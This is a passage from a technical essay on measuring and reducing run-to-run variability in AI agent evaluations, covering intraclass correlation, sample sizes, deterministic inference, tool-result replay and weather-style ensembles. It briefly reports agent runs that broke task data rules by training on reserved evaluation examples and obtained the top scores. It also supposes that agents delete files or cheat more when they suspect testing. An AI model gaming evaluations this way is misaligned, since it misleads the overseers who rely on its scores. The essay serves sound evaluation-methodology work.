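Some researchers summarise the two kinds of variance in one number, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

An intraclass correlation (ICC) of 1 means the agent always solves or always fails each task, and an ICC of 0 means it has the same chance of success on every task. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured the ICC for two OpenAI models with web search. Each model made 64 attempts at every question in GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants.

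| GAIA level | Questions | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 53 | 0.561 | 0.774 |
| 2 | 86 | 0.662 | 0.745 |
| 3 (hardest) | 26 | 0.304 | 0.629 |

A higher ICC doesn't mean a steadier score, so Mustahsan and colleagues' advice to trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC rises too is questionable. On level 3, GPT-4o answered 6.6% of questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 44.2%. Together with the ICCs, these accuracies imply that one pass over the 26 questions has a standard deviation of about 4 points for GPT-4o and 6 points for GPT-5. GPT-4o has the lower ICC mainly because it fails almost every task, so its success rate differs little between tasks. An agent with a 95% chance of success on every task would have an ICC of 0, though few people would call it unreliable.

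The estimates also fell as runs accumulated, from 0.428 with two runs to 0.304 with 64 for GPT-4o on level 3. Mustahsan and colleagues therefore suggest at least 32 runs for hard tasks. Much of the fall comes from their formula, which estimates σ_b² from the spread of the task averages. That spread includes run-to-run noise equal to σ_w² divided by the number of runs. Subtracting this amount would remove most of the bias, so fewer runs could give a fair, though less precise, estimate.

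### How many passes a comparison needs

To plan a comparison, an evaluator chooses the smallest difference Δ worth detecting. For two agents with the same standard deviation σ between passes, the number of passes each one needs is

n ≥ 2 × [(z₁ + z₂) × σ / Δ]²

where z₁ is 1.96 for a 5% significance level and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points:

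- To detect 2 points, n is at least 2 × (2.8 × 1.5 / 2)² ≈ 8.8, so each agent needs 9 passes.
- To detect 1 point, n is at least 2 × (2.8 × 1.5 / 1)² ≈ 35.3, so each agent needs 36 passes.

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many passes. On 500 tasks, 36 passes by each of two agents come to 36,000 runs. Detecting a one-point difference would take 8 passes per agent at the smallest spread in the KTH study (0.7 points) and 51 at the largest (1.8 points). The formula covers only a fixed set of tasks, so even 36 passes don't show that the higher-scoring agent would also score higher on other tasks. Tools like these are well established, but evaluators adopt them unevenly, according to *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*.

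Comparisons on a single task can need even more runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, then scored it on flights the agents never saw. They ran each of six combinations of agent software and model 52 times. The typical standard deviation within one combination was 0.0107 on their accuracy scale, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst averages. When they compared two combinations that used the same model, with three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling two such combinations apart would have taken between 39 and 113 runs of each.

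Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, for example by training on examples reserved for evaluation. The seven highest-scoring runs were all among these ten, so someone who ran an agent many times and kept the highest-scoring result would probably have picked a run that broke the rules.

Picking the best of several variants can also exaggerate an improvement, even when nobody cheats. Nguyen tried five variants of an agent on 48 tasks, twice each, and chose the highest scorer, which was 6.2 points ahead of the original. Even if all the variants had been equally good, the highest scorer would have led by an average of 2.4 points by chance. On new tasks, the chosen variant scored 0.35 points below the original.

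### Newer models

Stronger models can be much more repeatable, mainly because they have fewer tasks that they solve on some attempts and fail on others. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 tasks on a desktop computer five times each. It fully solved 42 tasks every time, two tasks four times out of five, and six tasks never. Allowing five attempts instead of one therefore raised its score only from 87.2% (pass@1) to 88.0% (pass@5).

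*AgentPersonaBench* (2026) ran two GPT-6 models three times on hundreds of tasks with simulated users. Overall pass rates had standard deviations of at most 2.0 points, but two runs of the same task agreed only 74% to 92% of the time. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the mid-range model GLM-5.1 five times and found a standard deviation of 0.94 in its overall score on a 100-point scale, although half of the 32 test cases passed on some runs and failed on others. In both cases the overall score looks stable because changes on individual tasks mostly cancel.

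On tasks with graded scores, a single run of a frontier model can be very misleading. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) ran one configuration of Astra five times on each of 29 scientific prediction tasks and found an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.655, with a confidence interval of 0.389 to 0.846. On the task of ranking 19 versions of an underwater adhesive, all five runs finished normally, but their scores ranged from 0.238 to 0.975.

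The spread also differs between models on the same benchmark. *EvoWeb* (2026), which tests agents on web applications whose requirements keep changing, repeated its evaluation three times. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Three repeats give only rough estimates, but with a sixfold difference, evaluators shouldn't use an error bar measured on one model for another.

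The largest spreads probably come from very small tests. *AgentSWE* (2026) evaluated the same starting agent five times on Terminal-Bench and got a standard deviation of 14.5 points. Since pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is never more than 0.25, the score on N independent pass/fail tasks can't have a standard deviation above 0.5/√N, which is 5.3 points for 89 tasks. A value of 14.5 suggests that each evaluation used only about a dozen tasks, or that a shared disturbance moved many results at once. With only five measurements, chance may also have inflated the figure. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), two evaluations of one model differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks, but by about 11 points on one with only 50 tasks.

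### Do longer runs give noisier scores?

Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer runs to have more variable results, because an early difference has more steps in which to grow, but their study didn't compare tasks of different lengths. The paths plausibly drift further apart in longer runs. However, a pass/fail score depends only on the outcome, and its variance can't exceed 0.25 per task however long the run is.

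A simple model shows how the length of a task affects the variance of its pass/fail result. Suppose an agent must complete T steps and has an independent 99% chance of getting each one right. Its chance of success is 0.99ᵀ. With 10 steps, the chance is 90% and the variance is 0.09. With 69 steps, the chance is 50% and the variance reaches its maximum of 0.25. With 300 steps, the chance is only 5% and the variance falls back to 0.05. Adding steps therefore makes results vary more until the chance of success falls to about 50%, and less after that.

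The available data fit this pattern. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks that would take a person from under five minutes to over two hours. For each model, they divided the variance of task success rates on longer tasks (over 30 minutes) by the variance on shorter ones. The last column below gives the ratio that μ(1 − μ) predicts from the model's average success rates alone.

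| Model | Success, shorter tasks | Success, longer tasks | Measured variance ratio | Ratio predicted from success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.60 | 2.44 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.4% | 81.8% | 2.48 | 2.82 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.7% | 72.7% | 2.37 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.1% | 44.6% | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Mistral Nemo | 31.8% | 13.8% | 0.42 | 0.55 |
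| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Khanal and colleagues call a high ratio a sign of capability. A simpler reading is that the strong models' success rates fell from near 100% towards 50%, while the weak models' rates fell towards zero. Length adds little information once the success rate is known. The ratio also includes real differences in difficulty between tasks, so it doesn't measure run-to-run noise alone.

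Task length is hard to define. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls from an agent. Counting the agent's steps has a different problem, because repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out. In Nguyen's tests, successful runs averaged 45 seconds and failed runs averaged 84. Long runs may therefore look unreliable only because agents that get stuck keep going. A test that avoids this problem would compare short and long tasks on which the agent has the same chance of success.

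Long tasks make scores noisier indirectly, because they cost more to run and evaluators therefore use fewer of them. Cutting a benchmark from 500 tasks to 50 makes the standard deviation of its score about 3.2 times as large if the mix of tasks stays the same. The ceiling on variance applies only to scores with a fixed range. The cost of a run and the number of files an agent deletes have no fixed range, so their variance could keep growing as runs get longer.

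## What deterministic execution fixes and what it leaves

Evaluators can try to remove some of the variation between runs instead of measuring it. Engineers can now make a server give the same output for the same prompt regardless of what else it is processing, and a scaffold can record tool results and play them back. Together, these methods can repeat a run exactly. But an exact repeat doesn't show what the agent would do with a different seed or a slightly different prompt.

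### Fixing the order of addition

A batch-invariant kernel adds the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab wrote such kernels for the three operations that involve long sums:

- **Normalisation.** One core always sums the whole list of numbers for a token, even if this leaves other cores idle in a small batch.
- **Matrix multiplication.** The kernel uses the same tile size and hardware instruction for every batch. This cost the lab about 20% of the speed of Nvidia's standard library.
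- **Attention.** The kernel splits the earlier tokens into pieces of a fixed length, rather than into a number of pieces that depends on the batch. With 1,000 earlier tokens, it always makes three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

In the lab's early speed test, an ordinary server took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each with the model Qwen3-8B. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds. A version with a better attention kernel took 42 seconds, 62% longer than the ordinary server.

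Later estimates of how much deterministic execution slows inference vary with the model and workload. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives an average slowdown of 34% for the deterministic mode of SGLang, a widely used open-source inference engine. In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested much larger models and found that batch-invariant kernels cut the number of tokens generated per second by up to 74%.

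SGLang and vLLM, another widely used engine, offered batch invariance as an option in 2026. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the feature was still in beta in November, but developers had checked it on about 40 models, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b. It runs on chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, and vLLM Ascend's *Batch Invariance* lists some Huawei chips too. Some companies also build batch invariance into their own software. *DeepSeek V4 Infra* (2026) describes batch-invariant attention kernels DeepSeek wrote for V4.

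A deterministic mode is more useful for agents if it works with prefix caching, which keeps the key-value cache from one request to the next. A scaffold sends the whole growing context at every step, so without prefix caching the server would have to reprocess the earlier context each time. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists prefix caching as working with four of the six main attention programs that its deterministic mode supports.

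Turning on batch-invariant mode doesn't guarantee identical outputs. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* describes a vLLM test that compared speculative decoding with ordinary decoding in this mode. The outputs should always have matched, and they did on most hardware, but on one type of Nvidia GPU they sometimes differed. Evaluators who need exact repeats should therefore check that runs repeat exactly on their own machines.

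### Checking tokens and redoing the wrong ones

Rounding changes few tokens, so a server can also generate text in the usual fast way and correct it afterwards. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, do this in four steps:

1. The server generates a few dozen tokens in whatever batches are convenient.
2. It passes those tokens through the model again in a window of fixed size, so that this second pass always adds numbers in the same order.
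3. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, takes the second pass's token at that position and discards the rest.
4. It replaces the key-value cache entries for those tokens with the ones from the second pass, and continues from there.

The second pass is fast because a GPU can check many tokens at once much faster than it can generate them one by one. Step 4 removes the kind of cache errors that flipped later tokens in Khan and R's experiments. More than half of the requests needed no correction.

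LLM-42's main advantage is that it adds overhead only for the requests that need exact repeats. In a test where one request out of 11 needed determinism, SGLang's deterministic mode slowed the whole batch to 415 tokens per second, while LLM-42 ran at 911 and a server with no determinism ran at 931. But the LLM-42 prototype can't reuse its prefix cache between the turns of a conversation. This is a serious drawback for long agent runs, because the server would have to process the whole context again at every step.

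Zhao and colleagues avoid the second pass by keeping the batch size constant. Their system processes each prompt alone, then generates the answers in batches padded to a fixed size with dummy requests. The server can keep using most ordinary kernels, because they give a request the same result anywhere in a batch of a given size. The system produced 15% to 324% more tokens per second than with batch-invariant kernels.

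### Where the guarantee stops

All these methods stop other requests on the server from affecting a request's output, but the output still depends on the server itself. Zhao and colleagues promise identical output only for the same model weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and division of the model among GPUs. Changing any of these can change the arithmetic. A laboratory that upgrades its inference engine between two evaluations may therefore fail to reproduce its earlier outputs bit for bit, even if both versions are deterministic.

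A fixed seed is also not enough to make runs reproducible if the arithmetic isn't controlled. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed agent runs on made-up financial tasks. On a local machine with temperature 0 and a seed of 42, GPT-OSS 20B made the same decision in all eight runs on only 86% of 50 compliance cases.

Outside testers of a closed model can't choose the server's kernels or hardware, and the company may change the model without telling them. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder for agent runs that does not guarantee exact replay for remote models, on the grounds that running the same prompt a month later is a new experiment. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes software that instead reports how often the replayed actions match the originals. By contrast, a local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed repeated its output exactly.

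Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) note in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* that deterministic inference doesn't remove variation from an agent's tool results or from changing information. If a website shows a new price on the second run, the model receives a different prompt, and its answer can change even on a batch-invariant server.

### Recording and replaying tool results

The usual remedy is to save every tool result and return the saved copy when the agent makes the same request again. A recorder can save the model's messages in the same way, and then the whole run can be replayed without the model. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) gives four conditions for such a replay to be exact:

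- The task, starting state, code and settings stay the same.
- The scaffold always behaves the same way when it gets the same inputs.
- The recorder captures every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the run.
- The replay returns a saved result only after checking the position and content of the request.

A full replay helps developers examine an incident, but it can't show whether the incident would happen again, because the model never runs. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) replay only part of the run and execute the rest with new code. In one example, a customer asks to sell about $1,000 of stock and a faulty tool sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. To test a repair, the developer replays the model's original request and runs the repaired tool on it.

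These tests caught the faulty code and passed the repaired code in all six examples. Chawla and Koul then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, and the tests caught every change that let the unsafe action through again. A test that replayed everything caught none of them, because the tool's code never ran. The examples had only three steps each and used simulated models, so they show that the method works but don't show how well it works on long runs.

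Replay fails when a live agent takes an action that wasn't recorded. Suppose the recorded run on the login bug opened the login file, but in the rerun one token changes and the agent searches the project for "password" instead. Returning the next saved result would give the agent the contents of the login file rather than search results, and stopping with an error would end the run.

Chawla and Koul's software raises an error if the agent calls a tool more or fewer times than in the recording. That check counts calls by name and doesn't compare their arguments, so a search for "passwd" could get the result recorded for "password" without any warning. This is why the fourth condition in *Repair or Resample?* requires checking the content of each request.

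For coding tasks, a better solution is to restore the project to its original state and actually run the tools. The agent can then issue any command and get a correct result, as long as the command depends only on files inside the container. A live website is harder to reproduce, because no recording contains every page an agent might visit.

Deterministic inference and recorded tool results therefore work best together. If the model produces exactly the same tokens, it issues the same commands, so the recording always contains a result for each one. Replaying those results keeps the model's later prompts the same.

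Evaluators also need to decide whether to compare only final decisions or the tool calls as well, because runs that reach the same decision can call different tools. In Khatchadourian's study, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same decision in all three runs on 84% of the data-repair cases, but it called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. In one case, involving a trade with a negative price, all three runs ended with a decision to quarantine the record, but only one of them called the tool that alerts a human.

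### Identical reruns, different decisions

Even when every rerun is identical, a harmless change to the prompt can lead to a different result. *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026) tested this with committees of five language models that discussed a policy question for 20 rounds. The 12 scenarios, two each on immigration, health, income, climate, speech and AI governance, each offered three options. In every round, each member wrote an argument and stated its preferences among the options. Members could see a window of 15 earlier arguments.

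In the main experiment, all five members were copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, running at temperature 0 on a single GPU with deterministic settings. Rerunning the whole 20-round discussion unchanged gave identical results. Shimao and colleagues then prepared 20 versions of each scenario: the original, ten rewordings written by an AI, and nine versions with only the formatting changed. They checked by hand that the facts, numbers and options stayed the same.

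The different versions often led to different final decisions. Shimao and colleagues define fragility as one minus the share of versions that give the most common decision, so a fragility of 0.60 means the most common decision came from 40% of the versions. Fragility was highest in four scenarios, which covered health, income, speech and climate.

To measure how quickly the discussions moved apart, they averaged the five members' preferences in each round and calculated the mean distance between every pair of runs:

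D(t) = [2 / (R(R − 1))] × Σ ‖p̄ᵢ(t) − p̄ⱼ(t)‖

Here R is the number of runs, p̄ᵢ(t) is the committee's average preference in run i at round t, and the sum covers all pairs of runs. The divergence index is the slope of a line fitted to the logarithm of D(t) from round 3 to round 20. A positive index means the runs tend to move apart. In the deterministic experiment, the index was positive in almost every scenario.

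Discussion was only part of the cause. When the members of the same committees each judged the question once, independently, the decision still changed between some versions. Fragility was usually lower than after a full discussion.

Shimao and colleagues also tested committees through commercial services at temperature 0. Here they repeated exactly the same prompt, usually 20 times per setting. These are the divergence indices for one health scenario:

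| Committee | No assigned roles | Assigned roles |
|---|---|---|
| Five copies of GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0221 | 0.0541 |
| Five different models | 0.0947 | 0.0519 |

An index of 0.0221 means that the distance between runs grew by about 46% from round 3 to round 20, and an index of 0.0947 means that it grew fivefold. Assigning roles increased divergence in committees of identical models but reduced it in committees of different models, so more diversity doesn't always make a committee less stable.

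Shorter memory made the discussions diverge more slowly. Cutting the window from 15 earlier arguments to 3 lowered the index in all four scenarios tested, and cutting it to 1 lowered the index in both scenarios where that was tested. This suggests that members amplify differences by repeatedly reacting to old arguments. But the memory tests used the commercial services, so they don't show how much a shorter window would help on a deterministic server.

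Shimao and colleagues say they don't claim to have proved chaos in the mathematical sense, and they call their index an operational measure of instability. Their caution is justified, because the preferences for three options can only move a limited distance apart and a positive slope over 18 rounds doesn't establish a steady exponential rate. A rewording is also a much larger disturbance than a rounding error.

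The experiment shows that bitwise reproduction and stable decisions are separate properties. The committees only exchanged text, so applying this result to tool-using agents is an inference. A coding agent gets feedback from tests, which may bring diverging runs back to the same outcome, but the committees had no feedback from outside the discussion.

### The case for and against deterministic evaluation

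Determinism is most clearly useful for debugging. If a fault appears only when the server handles a particular batch, an engineer who can't reproduce the output may never find it. Determinism also helps with audits, since an auditor with access to the model and settings can rerun a published transcript and confirm that the model produced it.

Deterministic execution also helps with paired comparisons, but only to a limited extent. Suppose an evaluator tidies up the scaffold's code and expects no effect on the agent. If every trajectory matches the old one exactly, the change had no effect on those tasks, which noisy runs could never fully establish. But if the change alters the prompt, the two runs will probably soon diverge, and after that chance affects them independently, even with a shared seed. The evaluator can then learn little from one pair of runs about which version is better.

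The strongest criticism comes from Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*. They accept that exact repeats are valuable for debugging, regression tests and some kinds of training, but oppose making them the norm for evaluation. They argue that a language model defines a probability distribution over answers, and that a single deterministic answer hides the rest. They would rather evaluators aim for stable distributions and stable meaning than for identical text.

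Their argument is most important for safety tests. Let q be the probability that a sampled answer to some prompt is harmful. The chance of at least one harmful answer in k independent samples is

r = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q at 1% and 16 samples, r is about 15%. If the answer at temperature 0 happens to be safe, a test that uses only that answer will measure the prompt's risk as zero, no matter how many times the test is repeated.

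Joshi and colleagues' figures are weaker evidence than their formula. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they report a harmful response rate of 6% at temperature 0 and 32% with sampling. But the second figure counts a prompt as a failure if any of eight samples is harmful, so it combines the effects of randomness and seven extra attempts. If every prompt carried the same risk, 32% over eight samples would mean only 4.7% per sample, which is less than the 6% at temperature 0. If the risk were concentrated in a few prompts, the average per sample could be much higher. The comparison therefore can't show whether temperature 0 understates the risk of a single sampled answer. They also introduce the pattern across models with "in our simulations", so it is unclear to what extent the numbers come from real model outputs.

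Their test of robustness to rewording has a similar problem. It compares one answer at temperature 0 with the majority vote of ten sampled answers, and voting alone can improve accuracy.

Bjarnason and colleagues' coding tests showed that an agent can be much weaker at temperature 0, where it always chooses the top token, than with sampling. This is a good reason not to rely on temperature 0, but a deterministic server can also use sampling.

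### Many seeds, each replayable

Evaluators can combine random sampling with exact repeats by running the agent many times on a deterministic server and recording a different seed for each run. According to SGLang, responses then vary between seeds but are always the same for a given seed. vLLM's example of batch-invariant mode uses a temperature of 0.7 with a fixed seed. Together, the runs show the range of the agent's behaviour, and evaluators can replay any of them.

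Suppose an evaluator runs the login task 20 times at temperature 1, with seeds 1 to 20, and in run 13 the agent deletes an important file. The 20 runs estimate how often this happens just as well as 20 ordinary runs would. The evaluator can also repeat run 13 with extra logging, for example to see how close the model came to choosing another command. A saved transcript is enough to read what the agent did or to restart it from an earlier step with new seeds. Replay also lets the evaluator record internal calculations that nobody saved the first time and check that the transcript is genuine. Announcing the seeds in advance also makes it harder to run the test repeatedly and publish only the best results.

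In deterministic mode, SGLang uses a seed of 42 unless the user supplies another. An evaluator who forgets to change it could run the same task 20 times in a frozen environment, get 20 identical trajectories, and wrongly conclude that the agent is perfectly reliable. An agent run also involves many requests to the model, so the scaffold should derive a new seed for each request from the run's seed and record both.

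Deterministic execution reduces the number of runs that an evaluator can complete in a fixed amount of computing time. If deterministic mode takes 34% longer, the time needed for ten ordinary passes is enough for only about seven and a half deterministic ones. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points per pass, the standard error of the average score rises from 0.47 to 0.55 points. That small loss of precision is worth accepting if a single run might need investigation, but not if only the average score matters. An evaluator could also run most passes normally and a smaller set deterministically, as long as the deterministic set includes enough runs to catch the behaviour of interest.

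Different seeds vary only the random choice of tokens. All 20 runs share the same wording, tools and machine settings, so comparing them can't show whether a harmless rewording of the prompt would change the result, or whether a memory limit has lowered every score. To detect such effects, the evaluator also has to vary the prompt and the environment, and record those changes along with the seeds.

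The idea has been only partly tested. Shimao and colleagues reproduced long discussions exactly, but at temperature 0 and without tools. Suzuki got identical answers from a batch-invariant server under load, but each answer came from a single prompt. A convincing test would repeat long runs with sampling and real tools on a busy server, and measure how many matched token for token.

For a closed model, only the company that runs the server can build such an ensemble. Outside evaluators can repeat their runs and save every message and tool result so others can check the scoring. They can't confirm that a particular seed produced a particular run unless the company gives them access to a deterministic server or repeats the run for them.

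## Ensemble forecasting and what the spread of runs can show

Running an agent with many seeds produces an ensemble in which only the random draws differ. Weather forecasters change much more between runs. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which has run ensembles since 1992, varies both the starting state of the atmosphere and the physics of its model, because both are uncertain. It can then check the spread of the forecasts against the weather that follows. Evaluators could use the same method and checks, but they would have to decide what to vary.

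### How a weather centre builds an ensemble

A forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state, which combines recent observations with an earlier forecast. The estimate is always slightly wrong, and the errors grow. ECMWF therefore makes 51 forecasts instead of one, as its *Fact sheet* explains. One of them, the control forecast, uses the best estimate and the unaltered model. The other 50 start from slightly different states and use slightly different physics.

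ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026) describes the method in use since May 2026:

1. The centre adds random noise to the observations, about as large as their estimated errors, and works out the starting state again. It does this 50 times.
2. It adds further small changes based on singular vectors, the patterns of error that would grow fastest over the next 48 hours.
3. During each forecast, it randomly varies 27 uncertain elements in the model's formulas for processes such as convection, cloud and radiation.
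4. It runs every forecast 15 days ahead and reads probabilities from the set. If 36 of the 51 have rain in London on Thursday, the chance of rain is about 70%.

The second step is needed because adding noise to the observations alone didn't produce a reliable ensemble. The model's state has about a billion dimensions, so 50 random changes can easily miss the ones that matter to the forecast. A small spread among the runs could then mean either that the weather is predictable or only that the ensemble left out those changes.

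The spread varies from day to day. *Ensemble forecasting* (Leutbecher and Palmer, 2008) shows two sets of forecasts for Hurricane Katrina's path, made 12 hours apart on 26 August 2005. The first set scattered widely, but the second was much tighter, and the hurricane stayed close to the path that most of its members had predicted. A single forecast would not have shown this difference in confidence.

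ECMWF's *Medium Range Ensemble* describes the control as only one member of the ensemble and warns against treating it as the real forecast and the rest as variations on it. Similarly, an agent's run at temperature 0, or with the evaluator's original prompt, has no special status.

### What the spread should predict

A probability forecast is reliable if events forecast with probability p happen in a fraction p of cases. Leutbecher and Palmer call an ensemble perfect if its members and the true state are all independent draws from the same distribution, so that the truth behaves like one more member.

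Forecasters want the narrowest ensemble that is still reliable, because reliability alone isn't enough. Fifty past days picked at random from the same season would make a perfectly reliable ensemble, since today's weather is one more draw from the same climate, but they would give no information about this week.

In a perfect ensemble, the spread predicts the typical size of the error. Suppose the m members and the truth x_T all come from a distribution with variance σ², and let x̄ be the average of the members. The truth is independent of the members, so the variances add:

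E[(x_T − x̄)²] = σ² + σ²/m = (1 + 1/m) σ²

The first part is the luck of the draw that becomes the truth, and the second is the error in the average. (Here the variance estimated from the members divides by m − 1. Leutbecher and Palmer divide by m, so their correction factor is (m + 1)/(m − 1).)

If ten evaluation passes have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is typical of repeated coding evaluations, an eleventh pass will typically differ from their average by about 1.6 points (√1.1 × 1.5). If the scores are roughly normally distributed, 95% of such passes will fall within about 3.6 points of the average, so a score of 57 after an average of 60 is no reason for alarm.

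The standard error of the average is only 0.47 points. It describes how precisely ten passes measure the expected score, but readers can easily mistake it for the likely error in predicting the next pass. If a second laboratory also averages ten passes with the same set-up, the two averages will typically differ by √(2/10) × 1.5, or about 0.7 points.

On a single pass/fail task, the success rate completely determines the spread across runs, so the spread adds no information. The spread is more useful for overall scores, graded tasks, costs and counts of actions.

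Independent reruns of the same set-up form a perfect ensemble for predicting another rerun, because they all come from the same distribution. Forecasters can't assume this of their ensembles, so they have to test whether the spread matches the errors. A single case isn't enough, since even a perfect ensemble sometimes has a small spread and a large error. Leutbecher and Palmer took 89 forecasts at 2,160 locations, sorted the results into 20 groups by spread, and compared each group's spread with its typical error. The two agreed fairly well at 5 and 10 days ahead. At 2 days, errors were smaller than predicted in the groups with large spread and larger than predicted in those with small spread.

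### Rank histograms

Another test uses only the order of the values. It sorts the m members from lowest to highest and records where the truth falls. The truth can fall below all the members, between two neighbours, or above all of them, which gives m + 1 possible positions. In a perfect ensemble, each position has the same probability, 1/(m + 1), because nothing distinguishes the truth from the members. A rank histogram shows how often the truth falls in each position over many forecasts, and for a perfect ensemble it should be roughly flat.

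If the true value falls at the two ends too often, the histogram is U-shaped, which usually means that the ensemble is too narrow. A hump in the middle suggests that the ensemble is too wide, and a slope means that its members tend to be too high or too low. A U shape can also appear when an ensemble has the right width but sits too high in half the cases and too low in the other half.

It is normal for the truth to sometimes fall outside the range of an ensemble's members. The probability is 2/(m + 1) for m members, which is 4% for 50 members but 18% for ten. An eleventh evaluation pass that scores above or below all ten earlier ones is therefore quite ordinary.

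Weather ensembles have often been too narrow. Leutbecher and Palmer report that the three major systems of the time had too little spread after about five days, possibly because they didn't represent model errors well enough. Some researchers similarly doubt that AI weather models respond enough to small changes in the starting state, but Leung (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and Predictability of Global AI Weather Models*, found that one model's forecasts of a typhoon's path could be sensitive to them.

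Evaluators could make a rank histogram from replications. For each combination of agent and benchmark, one laboratory would run ten passes, a second would run one, and they would record where the second laboratory's score ranked among the eleven. Scores on a fixed number of tasks often tie, so the laboratories would break ties at random to avoid biasing the histogram. An average of five results per position would require at least 55 comparisons, so this is a project for many laboratories rather than one paper.

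### Why another laboratory's result falls outside

Applying these methods to agents is an inference from weather forecasting, but the main problem is clear from the evaluation results: identical reruns capture only sampling and numerical noise. A second laboratory may also use a different scaffold, hardware, prompt wording, or amount of memory. In the KTH tests, changing Devstral-2's scaffold lowered its average by almost 29 points, which no number of reruns with the first scaffold would have revealed.

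Most changes of laboratory are probably less drastic. Suppose they shift an agent's expected score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 points. The typical gap between the first laboratory's ten-pass average and one pass in the second is then

√(1.1 × 1.5² + 3²) ≈ 3.4 points

This is more than twice the 1.6 points estimated from the reruns. If the scores are roughly normal, the second laboratory's result falls outside the range of the first laboratory's ten results about half the time, instead of 18% of the time. A rank histogram of such comparisons would have a deep U shape.

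Extra passes by the first laboratory would hardly help, because even a perfect estimate of its own expected score would leave a typical gap of √(1.5² + 3²), or about 3.35 points.

### Varying the set-up on purpose

To predict what other laboratories will find, an evaluator can build an ensemble from set-ups that they might reasonably use. For a benchmark of coding tasks like the login bug, the evaluator could prepare:

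- five wordings of each task with the same facts and requirements
- two or three scaffolds in common use
- memory limits from the recommended amount to three times as much
- two types of GPU, and two inference engines

Each configuration combines one randomly chosen option from every line. Rewording the task resembles changing the atmosphere's starting state, while changing the scaffold or the memory limit is closer to changing the weather model's physics, because it affects every later step.

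Running each configuration twice separates the two kinds of variation. Suppose an evaluator makes two passes with each of ten configurations. The passes within a pair have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the ten pair averages have one of 3.2. Each pair average still contains some run-to-run noise, with a variance of 1.5²/2, so the configurations themselves vary by

√(3.2² − 1.5²/2) ≈ 3.0 points

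The exercise takes 20 passes, the same as running one configuration 20 times. It gives a less precise score for any single configuration but a much better estimate of how much the score depends on the configuration. The figure of 3.0 is still rough because it comes from only ten configurations.

One objection is that the choice of perturbations is arbitrary. An evaluator can narrow the spread by picking slight rewordings, or widen it to discredit a benchmark by including a scaffold that barely works. The resulting probabilities describe only the set-ups the evaluator chose, and there is no agreed population of laboratories to sample fairly.

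Forecasters have the same difficulty. When Leutbecher and Palmer wrote their review, the Canadian, British and American weather services and ECMWF each perturbed their starting states differently. Leutbecher and Palmer attribute this variety to limited knowledge of the sources of uncertainty and to the difficulty of comparing methods fairly. ECMWF still says it is hard even to define a truly random sample of starting states, because nobody knows their distribution exactly.

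Forecasters can check their choice of perturbations against each day's weather. If the weather keeps falling outside the ensemble, they can change the perturbations or use past errors to widen the forecast. Evaluators rarely get this feedback, because few laboratories repeat each other's tests. Until more do, it is best to report the spread over chosen set-ups as a sensitivity range and list everything that varied. After enough replications, evaluators could start to treat the spread as a forecast. For example, if other laboratories' results typically differed from the original by twice as much as predicted, evaluators could double the spread.

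Perturbations can also distort the behaviour that an evaluator wants to measure. Leutbecher (2009) reports that an early version of ECMWF's random physics made very heavy rain in the tropics about three times as frequent as in the unperturbed model, although it still improved the ensemble's probability forecasts. In a safety test, a reworded prompt might make an agent more suspicious that someone is testing it, and so change how often it cheats. Comparing the average of the perturbed runs with that of unperturbed runs would reveal such a shift, but not which set of runs is closer to real use.

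Which changes to make also depends on the evaluation's purpose. If ten mild rewordings produce similar scores, the agent may be robust, or the rewordings may not have changed anything it is sensitive to. The same ambiguity led ECMWF to use singular vectors. An evaluator looking for weak points should pick changes likely to matter, such as a tight memory limit on tasks that involve large packages. Those runs can show how far a score might move, but they shouldn't count towards its average as if they were typical.

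### The climate modellers' consistency test

Climate modellers use ensembles to check whether results from a new machine are consistent with those from the old one, a narrower question that evaluators also face. Moving the Community Earth System Model to another computer changes the rounding, and within a short simulated time the two versions produce completely different weather. Modellers used to run the new version for several hundred simulated years and ask a senior scientist to judge whether the climate looked the same.

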